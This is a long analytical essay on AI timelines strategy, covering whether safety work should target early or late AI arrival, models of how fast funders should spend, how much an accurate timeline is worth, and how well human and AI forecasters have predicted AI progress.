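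Greenblatt, replying to Ord, thought most people should focus on short timelines. One reason was that work for short timelines would usually remain useful if AI took longer, while work for long timelines tended to be less useful if AI came early. For example, researchers who learn to monitor today's models can use some of those skills on later ones, but a plan to train schoolchildren as AI researchers would achieve almost nothing if AI arrived in 2028.

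Suppose work for short timelines is worth 10 if AI comes early, and work for long timelines is worth 10 if AI comes late. If the short-timelines work keeps 70% of its value when AI comes late, and the long-timelines work keeps 20% when AI comes early, the short-timelines work is better whenever the probability of early AI is above 27%. If both kept the same share, that probability would have to exceed 50%.

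The 70% figure is invented, and the true share probably varies a lot between projects. Forethought agrees that research aimed at short timelines builds a community that could later move on to other problems. But one person who replied to Greenblatt doubted that such work does little harm if AI takes longer, because Anthropic and other companies have used the possibility of early AI to justify building more powerful systems themselves. If those companies bring forward dangerous AI that was otherwise far away, a strategy for short timelines will have made the long-timeline scenario worse. Greenblatt had not meant to rule out harm, and thought people focused on short timelines should still consider it.

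Ord describes less extreme ways preparing for early AI can cause problems later. A campaigner might predict disaster by 2028 to get attention, then lose credibility when it doesn't happen. An organisation might compromise its values to please the companies and politicians that have power now, although others may have replaced them by the time AI becomes transformative.

This problem affects Levin's student less than someone who specialises in distant scenarios. As Levin notes, a master's degree is fairly flexible, and the student can decide in 2029 which problems to work on. A researcher who starts preparing today for AI in the 2040s has to guess how it will work and who will build it.

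### The value of preventing a takeover

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, which Mia Taylor and MacAskill wrote in January 2026, adds something the other arguments mostly leave out. Preventing an AI takeover does more good if humanity would then go on to have a good future. The benefit is:

Reduction in the probability of takeover × value of the future without a takeover

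The second term may depend on the date. Forethought compared scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 (short timelines), 2035 (medium) and 2045 (long). It estimated that the future without a takeover would be worth 30 to 50% more on medium timelines than on short ones. On that estimate, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as cutting it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

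Taylor and MacAskill each guessed four probabilities and multiplied them to get a figure. Each probability assumes that AI has not taken over and that the outcomes in the rows above it have gone well.

| Probability over roughly the next century | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not gain control of nearly all resources | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
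| No other global catastrophe, such as war or a pandemic | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| They reflect well on those values and manage to cooperate | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

Taylor's estimate of the value of the future on short timelines is almost five times MacAskill's, mostly because they disagree about how likely people with good enough values are to have power. This disagreement largely cancels out when each compares 2035 with 2027, so the 30 to 50% range makes their views look closer than they are.

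Most of the advantage of medium timelines comes from the two probabilities about values and reflection. If these were the same in 2027 and 2035, the advantage would shrink to about 4% in Taylor's estimate and 6% in MacAskill's. These two probabilities also have the least evidence behind them. Taylor called his numbers for both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill had particularly little confidence in the one about reflection.

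The note also estimates that the future is worth 55 to 90% more on medium timelines than on long ones, mainly because China is more likely to lead AI development by 2045. Both authors put the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China became dominant. The upper figure contains an arithmetic error, since Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the 0.14 in the note. Correcting it lowers Taylor's estimate from 93% to about 75%.

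Forethought presented all this as a rough calculation. Taylor and MacAskill had thought beforehand that the future would probably be best on long timelines, but afterwards they said that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have favoured short ones. They considered the formula more important than the numbers. That is reasonable, because someone who compares only how much they could reduce the risk of takeover leaves out half the calculation.

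The note makes different recommendations for three groups:

- **People doing direct work on takeover risk** should lean towards short timelines if they already know the field and can start immediately. So few people could help at short notice that each might reduce the risk by 30 to 50% more than on medium timelines.
- **Funders of that work** should lean towards medium timelines. Spending tens of billions of dollars well is difficult when there is little time to start projects or train researchers. If AI advances more slowly, funders may also have longer to pay for human-level AI researchers that people can control.
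- **People trying to improve the future after a takeover has been avoided** should tentatively lean towards long timelines. Their work matters only if humanity avoids a takeover, which the authors think is more likely when there is more time to prepare.

These recommendations are based on leverage alone, so each person still has to multiply the leverage in each scenario by that scenario's probability. Suppose a researcher could reduce the risk of takeover twice as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one. After allowing for the value of the future, the 2027 scenario has about 1.3 to 1.5 times the leverage. If the researcher thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely, they should still prepare for that one.

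The recommendation for direct workers has also become harder to act on since January. Little more than a year remains before the end of 2027, so the recommendation now applies mainly to people already in a position to influence an AI company or government.

### Dividing the work between dates

Delaney found the arguments for short timelines a bit stronger overall and suggested aiming at roughly the 30th percentile, the date by which someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. Interpolating between each forecast's published points puts that date around 2033 for Ord and late 2028 for Metaculus. Someone using this rule still has to decide which forecast to trust, and that choice could determine whether a five-year project is worth starting. Delaney called the rule very simplistic because people should ideally weigh the effects of their actions across every possible date.

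Ord told Wiblin that the community as a whole should cover every plausible arrival time for advanced AI, while each person specialises in whatever suits them. Delaney thinks staff at leading AI developers should focus on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if both groups agree on the probabilities. A policy adviser at an AI company can influence a decision next month, whereas a 16-year-old may have much more influence in 2040 than in 2028.

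The value of a project also depends on when AI comes. Forethought suggests that detailed plans for using existing safety techniques are most valuable if AI comes early. Building up AI safety research in China makes more sense if AI comes late, as does supporting candidates for state office, who may need a decade to reach national office.

When people specialise, the best choice for the next person depends on what everyone else is doing. If almost all current projects would produce benefits only before 2029, a newcomer might do more good on a slow project even if they personally expect AI soon. Ord suspects that the AI safety community neglects work that takes five years or more. Levin is not convinced that its current balance is far wrong. Someone who replied to Ord thought the community was badly prepared for early AI in one respect, because researchers studying problems other than alignment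 rarely ask how anyone would solve them in time. None of them had measured how much effort goes towards each period. Delaney suggested measuring it, and an inexpensive first step would be to survey AI safety organisations about when they expect each of their main projects to produce benefits.

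## How much are accurate timelines worth in models of safety spending?

A funder has to decide how fast to spend without knowing when advanced AI will arrive. Money spent in the next two years helps most if AI comes soon. Money that stays invested can pay for more work later, but it can't prevent a disaster that happens before it is spent. Several people have built models of this trade-off, and one of them calculated how much better a funder would do with the right timeline.

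### One funder and two kinds of spending

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence, and invests the rest. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models that the AI safety community could deploy. Influence is the community's control over how AGI is built, through personal connections or new laws.

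The funder chooses the spending plan that maximises the probability that AGI goes well:

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) describes how likely AGI is to arrive at time t, and Q(t) is the probability of success if it arrives then. The discount rate d, set at 2% a year, allows for other events that could make the work irrelevant, such as an unrelated catastrophe. Q depends on the stocks of research and influence and follows an S-shaped curve, so extra work achieves little when the community is badly unprepared, most in the middle, and little again once success is nearly certain.

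Returns to each year's spending diminish steeply. Doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more research (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23), and doubling its influence budget produces about 15% more influence (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15). This favours spreading the money over many years. Influence also fades by half in less than three years, so a funder gains little by buying it long before AGI arrives. But competition makes influence more expensive over time. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy only 2% as much.

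The funder starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% a year in the long run. The table shows the average share of its money the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. AGI safety is "easy" if the chance of success was already 25% in 2022, "medium" if it was 10% and "hard" if it was 4%.

| Difficulty | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
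| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The bottom row gives ranges because the figures differ slightly between parts of the post. Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3% at the time.

The date of AGI matters most when safety is hard to achieve. A funder who expects AGI by 2030 has to spend quickly or not at all, while one who expects it in 2050 can save until they have enough money to reach the level of spending where each extra dollar improves safety a lot.

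These percentages depend on about 40 inputs. Cook chose them after thinking about each for at least five minutes, and some got only five. He later added a run in which nearly all the inputs were uncertain. In that run, the best constant rate was 4 to 6% a year, and the best plan with one change of rate was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These results still favoured spending more than 3%, but by a much smaller margin than the 35% figure suggests.

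### Why Michael Dickens got lower figures

In an older model by Michael Dickens, who writes about when donors should give, the best spending rate was never above 5% a year. Making AGI safe takes an unknown amount of research in this model, and everyone dies if AGI arrives before donors have funded enough of it. If AGI is safe, donors benefit from whatever money they have left.

With a median date around 2050, the best spending rate peaked at about 3% a year. With a median only 10 years away, it was 5% a year for the first decade and 1 to 2% after that. With a median a century away, it was zero for the first 50 years.

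The gap is somewhat smaller than it looks, because spending 5% a year for a decade uses half of the money. The treatment of leftover money explains more of it. Cook and Corlouer gave leftover money no value, so their funder loses nothing by running down its savings before AGI arrives, whereas Dickens gave it some value. When Dickens gave it none in an earlier draft, the best plan spent a much larger share each decade, and sometimes everything that remained.

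Three other assumptions probably matter too:

- Dickens let donors turn any amount of money into research instantly, so they could wait and then spend a lot at once. Steeply diminishing returns to each year's budget make that wasteful in the later model.
- His donors earned ordinary market returns. A funder whose money grows by 20% a year can spend 20% and be no poorer, and Cook and Corlouer found that slower growth lowered the best spending rate.
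- He left out influence, which becomes more expensive the longer a funder waits.

Nobody has changed these assumptions one at a time to measure how much each contributes. But under both models, donors should spend faster if AGI is closer, and their recommended spending rates differ a great deal even when the date is the same.

### Philip Trammell's criticism

Philip Trammell, an economist who studies the timing of philanthropy, thought the Cook–Corlouer approach was broadly right for someone who could direct the entire AI safety budget. Most funders control only part of it, so their best plan depends on what other funders do and how they respond. If a small donor spends early and a large funder reacts by saving more, total spending may hardly change.

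Trammell had modelled timing as a simple game between funders, which partly explained why he reached different conclusions. But games quickly become too hard to solve as detail is added, and he was unsure which simplification suited AI safety better. Cook replied that treating funders in the field as one was reasonable because they share a goal. He also guessed that their work did little to change how AI companies behaved.

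Trammell also argued that the model contained mistakes large enough to make its numerical conclusions unreliable. His example was an optional "fire alarm", in which the funder learns that AGI is, say, exactly six months away and can quickly spend some of its remaining money. The model raises research spending to the power 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it, so the comparison between spending before and after the alarm depends on the units of money.

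Suppose the funder spends $800 million a year. In millions of dollars, 800^0.3 is about 7.4 and 800^0.05 is about 1.4, so the money buys roughly five times as much research before the alarm as after it. In billions, 0.8^0.3 is about 0.94 and 0.8^0.05 is about 0.99, so it buys slightly more research after the alarm, even though the choice of unit should make no difference.

Cook pointed out that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, so this mistake does not affect them. When he replied, he had not yet properly worked through the other mistakes Trammell listed. Cook's estimates of what a timeline is worth come from the same model, so their rough size is more informative than their exact values.

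### What it costs to plan for the wrong date

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, December 2022) compares two timelines: a short one with a median of 2027, and a medium one with a median of 2039, which was the Metaculus forecast at the time. Cook found the best spending plan for each timeline, then calculated how well each plan would do under both. The table gives U, the discounted probability of success, when safety is of medium difficulty.

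| | Short timeline is true | Medium timeline is true |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for the short timeline | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Plan for the medium timeline | 0.178 | 0.172 |

If the short timeline is true, a funder using the medium plan would raise U by 20%, from 0.178 to 0.213, by switching to the short plan. If the medium timeline is true, a funder using the short plan would raise U by 35%, from 0.127 to 0.172, by switching to the medium plan.

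The post's summary does not match these results. It gives 40% for a switch to short timelines and 20% for a switch to medium ones, which assigns the larger gain to the wrong switch. The figures in the body are more trustworthy because they follow from the utilities, and because Cook also writes that mistaken confidence in short timelines is the worse error.

A likely reason is that spending cannot be undone. A funder who wrongly expects AGI in 2027 spends heavily in the first few years, so by 2039 it has little money left and has lost most of the influence it bought. But one who wrongly expects AGI in 2039 has at least bought some research and influence by 2027. Correcting a mistake could help most when safety is hard, because when safety is easy the funder does fairly well on any schedule.

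Cook found little or no benefit when a funder's credence in the short timeline changed by less than 10 percentage points, and very little even when it moved between 40% and 60%. These changes lead the funder to adjust its plan only slightly, which makes little difference because the plan is already close to the best one.

In Cook's figures, the combined median is 2030 if the funder gives the short timeline a 50% chance, and 2028 if the funder gives it a 75% chance. A 10-point shift in that range therefore moves the median by about a year. On this model, a funder has little reason to pay for research that is likely to move its median from 2030 to 2029.

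### A ceiling of about 10%

Gains of 20% and 35% apply to a funder who was sure of one timeline and turned out to be wrong. A funder deciding whether to pay for research needs to know the value of perfect information, averaged over both possible answers. Cook did not publish that figure, but his four utilities are enough to calculate an upper limit for it.

Suppose the funder thinks the two timelines are equally likely. If it could learn which is true, it would always use the right plan, for an average U of (0.213 + 0.172)/2 = 0.1925. Without that knowledge, the short plan would average 0.170 and the medium plan 0.175, so perfect knowledge adds at most 0.0175, or 10%. The gain may be smaller because a compromise between the two plans could average more than 0.175.

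Cook also used a version of the model in which the funder manages the community's capacity (its skills, people and trust) instead of money. Each year the community can build more capacity or "crunch", using some of it up on direct work. He considered this version more relevant to individuals and teams. If the short timeline is true, the short plan scores 0.134 and the medium plan 0.113. If the medium timeline is true, they score 0.148 and 0.217. At even odds, a funder who knew which timeline was true would average 0.1755, and one who always followed the medium plan would average 0.165, so knowing the timeline can add at most about 6%.

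The same calculation gives different ceilings for people who start with other beliefs.

| Probability of the short timeline | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most that knowledge can add: money | 2% | 5% | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| Most that knowledge can add: capacity | 1% | 3% | 6% | 11% | 5% |

The ceiling for money is highest, at about 11%, when the funder gives the short timeline a 56% chance. The ceiling for capacity is highest, at about 12%, when that chance is 77%. A funder who already leans strongly towards one timeline can expect to gain only a few percent from the research, though they would gain much more if it proved them wrong.

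A study that picks the right timeline only 80% of the time adds about 5% if the funder starts at even odds and can use only Cook's two plans. For comparison, 10% more starting money raised U by about 5% in one run of Cook and Corlouer's model.

### What the ceiling leaves out

The calculation covers only when the funder spends. The model treats all research as a single stock, so a dollar buys the same kind of research whether AGI will come from today's language models or from something nobody has invented. But AGI's arrival date can also affect which projects are worth funding, such as tools for current models or general theory. If a project's value depends heavily on that date, choosing better projects could be worth more than choosing a better schedule.

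The model also leaves out any good or bad effects of published forecasts on governments and companies, and Cook and Corlouer assume that the funder cannot affect when AGI arrives.

The ceiling covers only the value of knowing which of two distributions is right. Even a funder who knows that the short timeline is correct faces a one-in-four chance that AGI will arrive after 2030. A more exact date would be worth more. When Cook and Corlouer added a fire alarm that warns the funder six months before AGI, and let it spend 10% of its money in that time, U rose by 36%. With a full year's warning and 20% of the money, U rose by 56%. Trammell showed that this part of the model depends on the unit of money, so the percentages deserve little trust. Still, they raise the possibility that recognising when AGI is months away is worth more than deciding in advance between 2027 and 2039.

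In other respects the ceiling is too high. The funder in the model keeps following the short plan even if AGI has not arrived by 2032. A real funder would notice and slow down, which would recover some of the loss from being wrong. A funder who expected AGI in 2039 could not recover losses this way if it arrived in 2027.

Cook also noted that the community was spending much less than the best plan required even on medium timelines. Even without a forecast, a funder spending that little should have spent more, whether timelines were short or medium. But Cook thought becoming convinced of short timelines was probably worth more than his figures show, because other funders had spent slowly and left good opportunities open.

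### Time lost to deliberation

Time spent thinking carefully about timelines could have gone into direct work. Cook sketched a toy model of this tradeoff in an appendix. In the model, someone deliberates for T years and produces nothing, then follows a better plan and produces more per year than they otherwise would have until AGI arrives. They have no reason to regret the delay if the extra output at least equals what they would have produced in those T years.

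Spending T years on deliberation is worthwhile if m × (N − T) > N, where N is the number of years until AGI and m is the factor by which the better plan increases the productivity of each remaining year. If AGI is 10 years away and m is 1.1, deliberation is worthwhile for up to about 11 months.

A 10% gain is a lot to expect, though. People cannot know in advance how they will change their minds, so Cook suggested listing several possible outcomes. In his example, someone gives short timelines a 60% chance. After deliberating, they have a one-in-two chance of moving to 80%, a one-in-four chance of staying at 60%, and a one-in-four chance of falling to 20%. With his capacity figures and a choice between only his two plans, deliberating raises expected output by about 1%, which justifies roughly five weeks of thought if AGI is 10 years away.

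Cook warned readers not to take the toy model seriously. It assumes that the person deliberating does no original research, and it counts only the benefit to that person. Someone who publishes their conclusions spends the time once, but many others can use the result, so five weeks is far too low a limit for professional forecasters whose work large funders read.

### How the 2022 inputs have aged

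The $4 billion starting figure soon went out of date. Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors in effective altruism had about $32.3 billion and that roughly 15% of it would go to AI risk. Of the $32.3 billion, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the month after they published.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the company's public offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). If 15% of that went to AI risk, it would be about $17 billion, over four times the starting figure in the 2022 model. Not all of the money will be available soon, and many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until next spring. But in the 2022 model, a funder with 10 times as much money should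 spend a much larger share of it each year, because such a funder can quickly reach the steep part of the S-curve.

Metaculus's median for general AI, which supplied the medium timeline, has also moved and is now late 2030. Cook's choice between 2027 and 2039 still resembles a current disagreement, since the AI Futures Project expects AI to outperform the best human researchers in 2027 and Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038. But a funder who correctly expected 2027 had more than four years to act in 2022 and would have about one now, so being right about 2027 might raise the chance of success by much less. Checking this would require running the model again.

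The assumption of constant returns to spending is also doubtful. Coefficient Giving reports that staff time is the main limit on its impact. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years. This is a reason to spend early on almost any timeline. The head of its AI grantmaking thinks most of the work is worth doing even if AI is a long way off, which would make knowing the exact date less valuable.

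### Newer models

In May 2026, Michael Dickens returned to the subject in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* to decide how fast to give away his own money. He aims to donate the same amount every year until the singularity, after which he expects his money not to matter. If the singularity were certain to be five years away, he would give 20% of his starting wealth each year, and if it were certain to be 10 years away, 10%. If the two dates were equally likely, he would plan half his money around each, giving 15% a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five. With a full probability distribution with a median of seven years, he should give around 20% in the first year and less in each later one.

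That is four times the highest rate in his older model. The earliest median he considered then was 10 years away, not much later than seven, but his other assumptions changed more. He now treats money as worthless after the singularity, and he assumes that equal yearly donations are best instead of calculating the trade-off between giving early and late.

Dickens left out investment returns because he expected about 5% a year after inflation, which would barely change the answer. A commenter thought specialised AI funds might return 50 to 100% a year, which would make waiting to spend far more attractive. Dickens replied that a few years of exceptional performance are poor evidence that it will continue.

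In Forethought's July 2026 conversation *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that donors should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI. They therefore reject the idea that AGI is a deadline for spending. They think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times by then, and that AI workers would remove the hiring problems that now keep organisations from growing quickly. MacAskill worries that the argument fails if donors can only learn to give well through slow real-world experience. On this view, a funder still needs to know when AI will take off in order to know when to start spending heavily.

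In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) reports MacAskill's draft estimate that a large donor might give 5% of its current budget before the end of 2029, but favours 30 to 50%. Carol N agrees that investments in AI could bring very high returns, but argues that many future donors already hold AI shares, so their wealth will grow as fast as the savings of a donor who waits. A donor with $1 billion might provide half of a field's funding this year, but if everyone's investments grow tenfold, the same donor's $10 billion could be tiny compared with what others are giving. Carol N also thinks that money spent now creates organisations that can use larger sums later, and that people may have lost much of their influence over events by the time an intelligence explosion is under way.

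*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a later stage of the same problem, when an AI company must decide how to divide its computing power among improving its models, making them safer and serving customers during an 18-month takeoff. In a scenario where catastrophe has a 75% probability at full speed, moving computing power from customers to safety research, with more of it early on, cuts the probability to 51%. Early research is more valuable because it reduces the danger for the rest of the takeoff. Just as Cook finds small gains from a more accurate date, Gan finds that a regulator loses little by committing to a constant share of computing power for safety before knowing how safety research works. The loss is larger if that research also makes AI more capable.

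In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the main unknown is again how productive safety research will be, rather than when AI will arrive. Neither paper estimates how much a more accurate arrival date would be worth, nor do Dickens, Forethought or Carol N. The dispute between MacAskill and Carol N suggests why a funder might want other information first. Their recommendations differ by a factor of 6 to 10, mostly because they disagree about how much other donors will give and how much good money will do later. A funder who knew the exact date of the intelligence explosion would still have to settle those questions before deciding how much to give away by 2029.

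## Does more forecasting work produce better forecasts?

Cook's figures show how much a funder gains from having the right timeline, but not whether paying for more forecasting would supply it. In other subjects, choosing forecasters carefully has made a large difference. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania and her colleagues found that superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Superforecasters have a much worse record on AI.

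### Forecasts of AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two large forecasting exercises. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject specialists estimated the risk of disasters this century and tried to persuade each other. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects predictions about AI from experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and compares them with what happens.

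The tournament's participants correctly expected AI systems to score so high on most existing benchmarks within a few years that the tests would stop being informative. But Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, was disappointed with the accuracy of forecasts about AI capabilities. In a comment on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, he wrote that typical experts and superforecasters often underestimated progress on benchmarks, with some exceptions. He thought documenting this was useful, but much less useful than identifying experts whom people should trust. The institute is now trying to find the best AI forecasters on the panel.

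In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including some he made after joining LEAP in August 2025. The table shows five of the comparisons.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
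| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as METR measures it | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

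Todd's own forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. This summer, top forecasters put the chance of AI solving one this year at 5%, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

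According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Forecasts that allowed six to 18 months for whatever those leaders promised within six months would have been fairly accurate. *AI 2027* was also among the most accurate forecasts, since events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as its scenario described.

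Forecasters did better on AI's effects on the wider economy. Most expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may even turn out too high. The complaint that forecasters underestimate AI therefore applies mainly to its capabilities.

Todd traced his errors to two habits. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He also had not fully appreciated that scores rise on a logarithmic scale, where going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as 10% to 20%. He had corrected both habits by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. The improvement came from a year of new evidence and noticing two mistakes, which takes much less work than assembling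 a larger panel.

Todd's comparison does not show whether any of these groups would have done better with more time, but people who study AI progress for a living have also made large errors. Early this year, a METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts made only a month earlier seemed much too conservative. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. That estimate has a range of 1.3 to 3 and includes some acceleration that AI did not cause, so Greenblatt's error may be smaller than it looks.

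### How much a year of results can settle

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project helps run a yearly survey in which hundreds of people predict benchmark scores, AI revenue and similar measures one year ahead. The organisers want to learn how fast AI is moving compared with what people expected, and who forecasts it best. They do not expect the predictions to guide important decisions.

A researcher at Epoch AI analysed the survey results and found that people who expected AGI before 2030 had scored about as well as people who expected it later. Greenblatt and METR's Ajeya Cotra came second and third, which some readers took as a reason to trust their timelines. Lifland follows both of their forecasts but thought the survey had too few questions to conclude much from it.

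A year of results is weak evidence about timelines because people with very different timelines can expect similar results next year. Suppose a particular benchmark result has a 60% chance if AGI is coming before 2030 and a 50% chance if it is coming later. Someone who thinks AGI before 2030 is 50% likely should raise that only to 55% after seeing the result (0.6/(0.6 + 0.5)). Ten such results would raise it to 86% if they were independent. But the same models usually do well on many tests, so ten good scores may provide little more evidence than one.

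This also makes it harder to interpret the errors Todd found. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that some experts think good forecasters could have made a single mistake through bad luck and repeated it across many related questions. Others suspect that the usual method fails for AI. Superforecasters normally start with how often similar things have happened and adjust a little for current circumstances. People who reasoned instead from a general theory, such as the scaling laws that relate AI performance to computing power, may have done better on AI, though that approach does worse in most other fields.

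The forecasters' errors seem more likely to come from their method than from bad luck, because they have had a chance to correct themselves every year since 2022 and have kept erring in the same direction. If the method is at fault, a funder who pays for a larger panel using it will probably get the same mistake, made with more confidence. A larger panel might do well from now on if the forecasters were just unlucky.

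The yearly survey can still be worth running even if it achieves only a little, because it takes little time. Lifland spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 edition and guessed that other people spent a combined 20 to 60 hours on it. Even so, Lifland thought the decision to run it again was close.

### Small errors and distant questions

The Founders Pledge commenter who doubted that any institution would act differently on 63% than on 65% was writing about precision. The Brier score gives a way to compare an error of that size with the errors forecasters have made about AI. If an event's true probability is p and someone forecasts q, their expected score is:

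Expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for being wrong. Forecasting 63% when the truth is 65% adds a penalty of 0.0004. Forecasting 5% when the truth is 50% adds about 0.2, 500 times as much. Nobody knows the true probability that a Millennium problem would be solved this summer, but if it was near 50%, finding the source of that one error would have helped more than removing hundreds of small ones. Better training and scoring can help with small errors, but large ones more often come from a wrong idea about how AI develops.

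Funders also base their priorities on questions whose answers won't be known soon, such as how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe or whether a policy would prevent one. Accuracy on short-run questions may not help much with these. Rosenberg reported that in the persuasion tournament, disagreements about AI's effects did not come from different expectations about benchmark progress. Two participants could agree on every benchmark score for the next three years and still disagree just as much about the risk of extinction, in which case funding more accurate benchmark forecasts would not help settle their disagreement.

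The accuracy of long-run forecasts is also hard to study, since researchers would have to wait decades for the results. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* mentions one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, but that study covered only human forecasters.

The institute's studies also include few experts who expect transformative AI, which makes it difficult to test their views against more gradual ones. Rosenberg was surprised by how few experts in AI companies and AI policy predicted the transformative effects that laboratory leaders and safety researchers talk about. The institute plans to recruit more people who expect transformative AI, and funders should learn more from this than from asking another hundred experts of the kind it already has.

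### AI forecasters

Judgmental forecasting now faces competition from AI. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander (2026) describes a typical system as a leading language model inside a program that takes it through a long research process, with instructions about which tools to use and when to delegate work to copies of itself.

In FutureEval, Metaculus compares these systems with its user community and with a group of professional forecasters. The answers don't exist yet when the systems make their predictions, so developers can't train on them. FutureEval includes a tournament in which outside developers enter bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the ten best bots has done against the professionals. A negative score means that the professionals did better.

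| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference of 0.26 points is far too small to show which team was better. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI might overtake the professionals by mid-2027. The bots have drawn level well before then, but they have not yet overtaken the professionals as a team. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

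Wilson also tried larger teams of bots. The ten best scored −0.26, but all 274 together scored −12.08. Pooling many opinions often improves a forecast because individual errors partly cancel out. Here, adding weaker forecasters hurt more than the cancelling helped, so a funder who pays for more forecasts can get a worse result.

Two other comparisons suggest the same thing. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores AI systems and people on a changing set of questions. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the institute announced in July that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters, meaning that it could not detect a difference between them. In September, an AI for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a tournament with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the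 AI forecasting company Preseen, treats such tournaments as weaker evidence than a strict head-to-head comparison.

### What cheap forecasts change

Human judgmental forecasting may be losing its marginal value. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question. *Tetlock Among the Machines* estimates that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week. Rosenberg expects AI to make high-quality forecasts more than 100 times cheaper. Private companies also have their own reasons to improve these systems. Hindustan Times reports that one of them, FutureSearch, has made 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio by betting on a prediction market. Donors therefore have little reason to pay people for ordinary short-term forecasts, except to keep a small group of professionals to check the AI forecasts against.

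The other interpretation is that cheap answers make it more valuable to choose good questions and apply what people learn. Suppose a team of superforecasters charges $5,000 for an answer, and staff spend another $1,000 worth of time turning a vague worry into a precise question and explaining the answer to the decision-maker. If AI reduces the $5,000 to $50, staff time rises from a sixth of the total cost to 95%. Making answers even cheaper would then save little, but halving staff time would nearly halve the cost of each forecast.

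AI could also answer questions that were impractical before. Rosenberg notes that policy researchers will be able to give it confidential documents, and decision makers have told the institute that this is especially important. AI can also produce huge numbers of conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens. Policymakers often find these more useful than a plain probability because they can use them to compare the likely effects of different policies.

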